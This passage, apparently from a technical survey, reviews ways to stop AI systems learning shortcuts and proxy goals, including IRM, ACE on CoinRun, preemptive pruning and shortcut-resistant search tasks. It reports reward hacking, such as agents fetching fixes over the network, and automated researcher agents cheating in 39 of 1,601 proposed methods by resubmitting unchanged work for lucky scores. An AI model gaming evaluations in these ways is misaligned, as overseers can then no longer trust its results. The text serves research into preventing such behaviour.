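Chen and colleagues tested the repairs beyond their targets. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. The repaired models also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations of several turns. The gains persisted when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimized against only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize.

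These tests show that a repair can work beyond the examples used to develop it, as the corrections to Claude Sonnet 4 did. But the researchers had chosen the failures and supplied several validated benchmarks for each. They note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, so the agents would have nothing to optimize against. They also didn't test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which Khursheed and colleagues found that a model could learn to break its rules.

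Chen and colleagues also found that correcting one failure can worsen another. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit in about 60 hours. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The rejection rule covered only those ten failures, so a repair that worsened an eleventh would have passed unless it also affected one of the few other properties they checked.

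Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The case for patching and the case against

The strongest argument for patching is that one repair can block many hacks at once. Xiaomi lists five ways its model looked up fixes, and all five used the network, so cutting off the network blocked them all. A repaired environment also stays repaired for every later model that trains in it, whereas a monitor has to work against each new model. Finding flaws gets easier as agents improve, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that repairing them does too. Developers may not need to find every flaw,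 because a hack that is rarely rewarded has little effect on training.

The case for patching is strongest in a closed training environment, where developers control every file and can list the ways into and out of the environment. Many of those repairs are unavailable once an agent is in use. An agent that handles email or looks up documentation needs the network, so its developers can't block a whole class of behaviour by disconnecting it. They have to rely on what the agent learned, and Gui's results suggest that blocking access to the answers doesn't by itself teach an agent to stop looking for them.

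The best argument against relying on patches, familiar from classifiers, is that somebody has to notice a flaw before fixing it. Discovering a flaw through one misread carton does little harm, but discovering it through an agent's attack on another company's servers does much more. Estimates from tests don't help much with such cases, because a rare, serious failure can easily be absent from 300 tests, or from 30,000.

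Patching also helps less with proxy goals than with reward hacks. In the original CoinRun levels, a hack agent would have found nothing to exploit and a monitor would have found nothing to flag, so developers following Xiaomi's procedure would have declared those levels clean after the first round.

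## Training meant to keep shortcuts from forming

If training never produced a proxy goal, developers would not have to catch one. Researchers have tried several methods with this aim, mostly on classifiers, and some work without anyone identifying the flaw beforehand. But when two rules fit the training data equally well, the data can't show which one people intended, so every method has to add an assumption or extra information.

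### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate the limit with an example small enough to check by hand. Every training example has a label, 0 or 1, and two cues that can also be 0 or 1, such as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Over the whole training set, the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time, in these combinations:

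| | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape agrees | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape may be the cue to trust, agreeing with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour agrees 80% of the time in pictures from one source and 90% in pictures from another, which averages 85%. But colour could equally be the cue that agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while shape agrees 80% of the time at one source and 70% at the other, which averages 75%. Both explanations produce exactly the percentages in the table.

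An algorithm that sees only the pooled pictures has to treat the two cases alike. Whether it learns to rely on shape, colour or both, its choice will be a mistake under at least one of the explanations once the unreliable cue stops agreeing with the label. More pictures of the same kind would only confirm the same four percentages. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever pooled data contain a shortcut feature that correlates with the label, some other explanation fits the same data and treats part of the shortcut as reliable.

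When two cues predict the training labels equally well, a record of each picture's source would distinguish them by showing which cue predicts the label consistently across sources. But this assumes that the consistent cue is the intended one, and an artifact can be consistent too.

### Invariant risk minimization

The best-known method that uses such records comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The paper's example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the landscape, because most of the cows in its training pictures stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The share of cows in pastures might be 80% in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, while a cow's shape stays the same. Engineers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards the information about these differences.

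Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the data in separate groups, called *environments*, and looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version trains a network Φ to minimize

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the network's average loss in environment e, λ sets the penalty's strength, and w is a dummy number that multiplies the network's output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the penalty is positive.

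Suppose a network uses only the colour of the digits and is 85% confident in its answers, which is ideal for the pooled data. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative is h × (q − p), where q is the confidence, p is the share of pictures in which the colour is right, and h = log(q / (1 − q)) is the size of the output, here about 1.73. In the environment where colour agrees 80% of the time, the network is overconfident and the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087. In the environment where colour agrees 90% of the time, the network is underconfident and the derivative is about −0.087. No level of confidence matches the accuracy of colour in both environments. A network that uses shape and is 75% confident has a derivative of zero in both, so it has no penalty. With a large enough λ, its loss plus penalty is lower than the colour network's, even though it gets more of the training pictures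 wrong.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on digits coloured in this way, but colour agreed with the label in only 10% of the test pictures. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% on the test pictures. IRM gave 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% on the test pictures, where a network trained on grey digits had a close 73.0%.

Lin and colleagues reran this experiment and added a second set of pictures in which colour was the reliable cue and shape was the shortcut. They compared IRM with two methods that get no environment labels. EIIL guesses the groups, and LfF (learning from failures) gives more weight to the examples that a simple network gets wrong. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

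| Method | Environment labels? | Shape is reliable | Colour is reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the reliable cue alone | Not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Every method without environment labels failed on one of the two sets. EIIL matched IRM when shape was reliable, but it relies on the network learning the shortcut first. When the network learned the right cue first, EIIL trained it to ignore that cue. Ordinary training did well on the second set only because the stronger cue happened to be the reliable one.

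IRM depends on training environments that differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset don't provide such differences, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can introduce new misleading correlations. Their guarantee covers only linear problems, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters in the learned representation, though two were enough in the digit experiment.

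Later tests were less favourable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple family of two-cue tasks in which the practical version of IRM finds a worse rule than ordinary training does. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of the original IRM code on another set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two different ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, while a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly. Lin and colleagues mention reports that IRM is less effective in large networks, largely because of overfitting. According to Delzer and Bender, standardized benchmarks of methods designed for changed conditions have often given mixed results, and ordinary training has sometimes matched or beaten the specialized methods. Two of the researchers who introduced IRM produced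 one of those benchmarks.

When environment labels are unavailable, Lin and colleagues propose inferring them from other recorded information, such as the time of a measurement or the location of a satellite photograph. Their method sorts the examples into the environments that make a penalty like IRM's as large as possible, and trains the network to make that penalty small. It did about as well as IRM did with the true labels. They also prove that it fails unless someone has recorded information that meets certain conditions.

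Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that IRM might also apply to reinforcement learning if each episode counts as an environment. This approach would not have helped with the original CoinRun levels, because the coin was by the end wall in every level.

### Keeping several hypotheses and asking a person

A system could instead learn several rules that fit the training data and leave the choice between them until later. Training several networks isn't enough by itself, because simplicity bias tends to lead them all to the same feature, so training has to make the rules differ. One method for classifiers gives a single network several outputs and penalizes agreement between them on unlabelled pictures from new conditions.

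Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried a version of this on an agent. (The first author is the Stuart Armstrong who wrote about the cleaning robot and the vases.) They call it *concept extrapolation*, meaning that the agent extends a concept it learned in training to situations where the concept is no longer clearly defined. Their algorithm, ACE, works like this:

1. The agent trains in the usual way on the original levels.
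2. It explores 50 levels in which the coin is somewhere else and records the first 50 steps of each. It gets no reward there.
3. ACE compares the recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and picks the one that shows what they want.
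5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested several agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right, jumping or dropping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE without the person's choice (pursues both candidates equally) | 65.42% |
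| ACE with the person's choice | 71.70% |

An agent that just moves right gets the coin by accident in more than half the levels, so Armstrong and colleagues measure progress from that baseline. The ordinary agent beat it by 3.6 percentage points and the ACE agent by 16.2, which they describe as a more than fourfold improvement. The share of levels in which the agent missed the coin fell from 41% to 28%. The agent's behaviour also changed as intended. In one level, the ordinary agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent went back for it.

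The person's choice added about six points and required only one answer. Choosing among more candidates need not take many more answers, since ten yes-or-no questions can narrow a thousand candidates to one if each rules out half of those left. It is harder to make sure the intended goal is among the candidates. The person also has to be able to tell the candidates apart from examples, which is easy for a coin and a wall, but candidate goals for an agent that handles email might look the same in most messages.

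This experiment doesn't show whether ACE would generate the right candidates in general. Aligned AI, the company that developed it, keeps the algorithm proprietary, and the researchers tested it on one game whose proxy goal was already well known. The paper's suggestion that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation" goes far beyond this evidence. The agent also had to spend time in levels with the coin moved before it could correct its goal, so ACE would not have helped an agent that first encountered such a level after deployment.

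### Keeping only what approved examples use

People who download a trained network often have neither its training data nor any pictures that contain the artifact. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) consider a user in this position who checks a few hundred pictures, finds that the network classifies them correctly, and sees nothing wrong in the heatmaps. The network might still respond to a tag that none of those pictures contains.

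Their remedy is to weaken whatever the network doesn't use on the approved pictures. Yudkowsky's programmers kept adding to a list of forbidden drugs, whereas this method starts from a list of what is permitted and reduces everything else. In the basic version, called EGEM, each neuron's activation is multiplied by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where E[a²] is the neuron's average squared activation on the approved pictures and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Let λ be 1. A neuron that responds to the shape of a horse and has an average squared activation of 9 keeps 9/10 of its strength. A neuron that responds only to the source tag has an average of 0, because no approved picture has a tag, so c is 0 and the neuron stops affecting the answer.

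Neurons often respond to several things at once, so an extended version, PCA-EGEM, finds the main directions in which the activations vary across the approved pictures, shrinks the directions that hardly vary, and converts the result back to neuron activations.

Linhardt and colleagues compared these methods with others using 700 correctly classified, artifact-free pictures per class, then tested each network on clean pictures and on copies that all had the artifact. With a small mark in the corner of handwritten digits, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy, and every method fixed most of the problem. With coloured patches on photographs of skin lesions, only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on the marked pictures by more than ten points, though it didn't remove the effect completely. PCA-EGEM was also usually the most robust on tasks involving the carton watermark. It didn't help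 against a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes, which the network had depended on only slightly.

The skin-lesion test also shows why further training on good examples isn't a substitute. Retraining the network on the clean pictures improved its accuracy on other clean pictures but left it virtually no better than the original on pictures with patches. Training on clean pictures didn't penalize the network for responding to patches, just as later training didn't penalize Brown and Young's maze agents for valuing an old target that never appeared in it.

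PCA-EGEM can also work on text. Linhardt and colleagues trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews. Adding the sentence to every test review cut accuracy from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. After they pruned the model using 2,000 reviews without the sentence, its accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% with the sentence added. The model apparently relied on the "fine" in "unrefined", since the shortcut didn't form when they left that word out.

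In another test, nobody had chosen the artifact. A network trained to recognize blond hair treated shirt collars as evidence against it. After pruning with 200 approved pictures per class, collars mattered much less, and the network correctly identified more blond men and more blond people wearing neckties. It identified fewer blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurred pictures, because their hair was hard to see and the network had relied on weaker cues that pruning removed.

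The user also has to decide how much to prune. Ideally, pruning would remove the artifact and keep everything useful, but the user can't measure its effect on an artifact that isn't in the data. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on approved pictures by at most 5%, and they suggest a limit of 1% to 5% as a rule of thumb. If there are too few approved pictures to cover all the legitimate features, the network loses some of those features too.

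The approved pictures also have to be free of the artifact, and a person judges this partly from heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations often fail to reveal unknown artifacts, so the person may approve pictures that contain one, and the method would then preserve the network's response to it. The same could happen with an agent that has a proxy goal. The end wall appears in every ordinary CoinRun level, so pruning based on approved runs through those levels would keep the features that respond to the wall.

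### Making the shortcut no cheaper

Designers can also change the tasks so that a shortcut saves no effort. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, did this for agents that answer questions by searching the web in many steps. They use "shortcut" for any low-effort route to an answer, even a correct one. An agent that learns from questions with shortcuts gets little practice in planning a long search and combining evidence.

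Questions can look hard and still have a cheap route. Suppose a question describes a musician with five clues about her teacher, her home town and the places she played. If one clue is a quotation that appears on a single web page, one search is enough and the other four clues add nothing. Deng and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the number of searches:

searches ≥ min over P of max{M(P), d(P)}

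P is any set of clues that identifies the answer. M(P) is the fewest searches that could supply the evidence for those clues. d(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each depends on a result of the one before. If all five clues together need four searches with a chain of three, that set gives max{4, 3} = 4. The quotation alone gives max{1, 1} = 1, so the bound for the whole question is 1.

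The length of a search is a poor guide to whether the question has a shortcut. In the OpenSeeker dataset, a strong search agent's successful runs took an average of 50.2 searches, but the correct answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. In 20% of those runs, the agent named the answer before finding it in any source.

Deng and colleagues identify four causes of cheap routes and build their questions to avoid them:

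| Cause | What they do about it |
| --- | --- |
| One source confirms several clues | Collect facts from different kinds of sources, and combine separate records into new facts |
| One clue is enough to identify the answer | Choose clues that are vague alone but specific together |
| The question contains names or numbers to search for | Leave out intermediate names, and replace "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century" |
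| The model already knows the answer | Start from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page |

They then have a strong agent attempt each draft question and revise the ones it solves too easily. Revising those drafts raised the average number of searches from 28.7 to 55.6, and the correct answer first appeared after 12.1 rounds instead of 5.4. The agent still named the answer before finding the evidence for it in 12.4% of successful runs, down from 15.7%.

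To test whether this improves training, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on four sets of 3,000 search records, all produced by the same teacher model. Three sets came from existing datasets and averaged 30, 65 and 100 searches per question. The models trained on them scored 55.7, 59.7 and 60.7 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The model trained on the new questions, which also averaged 100 searches, scored 63.9, or 3.2 points more than the model trained on existing data with the same average. Removing some of the controls from a full set of questions lowered the score from 61.9 to 58.1, and removing more lowered it to 54.9.

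This is evidence that blocking shortcuts makes better training material, but the benchmark measures skill at searching. A higher score doesn't show that the trained agent would refuse a shortcut if it found one. As with Xiaomi's hack agent, a more capable agent might also find shortcuts that the tester missed.

Blocking shortcuts by making clues vaguer can also leave a question with more than one valid answer. Deng and colleagues checked 150 questions by hand and found that, among drafts the testing agent could not solve at first, revision raised the share with a single valid answer from 72% to 90%. If developers used the other 10% for reinforcement learning, the reward function could score a valid answer as wrong.

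For a proxy goal, the corresponding change is to make pursuing the proxy reduce reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun failure and then placed the training coins at random within the last 20% of each level. The resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the level. This small change to the game was more effective than the similar one Langosco and colleagues made to the cheese's position in their maze.

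### What people still have to supply

Most of these methods don't require people to identify the shortcut. A hospital can record which scanner took each picture without suspecting that the scanner matters, and someone can approve examples without ever having seen a watermark. This is easier than listing every shortcut in advance, but it still requires judgement about what the system is for and how the conditions it is used in might change.

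People also have to choose the settings, such as λ in IRM or the strength of pruning, often without any data in which the shortcut fails. Lin and colleagues note that some methods that infer the groups automatically still need a small labelled set to choose them.

The table compares these methods with the repairs that developers make after finding a flaw, and with minimax regret and GRAFT.

| Approach | What people supply | When it can fail |
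| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches, such as adding the artifact to every class | The flaw's name, and usually examples of it | There is another shortcut that nobody has noticed |
| Invariant risk minimization | Environment labels | The artifact predicts the label equally well in every environment |
| Several hypotheses | Access to new situations, and a choice between candidate goals | The intended goal isn't among the candidates |
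| Preemptive pruning | Approved examples | The examples contain the artifact, or lack features the system needs |
| Shortcut-resistant tasks | A list of likely cheap routes, and answers that are certain to be correct | The trained agent finds a route that the testing agent missed |
| Minimax regret | A correct reward in rare cases, and a list of what can vary | The reward is wrong in a rare case, or the designers keep the crucial feature fixed |
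| GRAFT | A monitor that recognizes some of the misbehaviour | The monitor detects too little of it |
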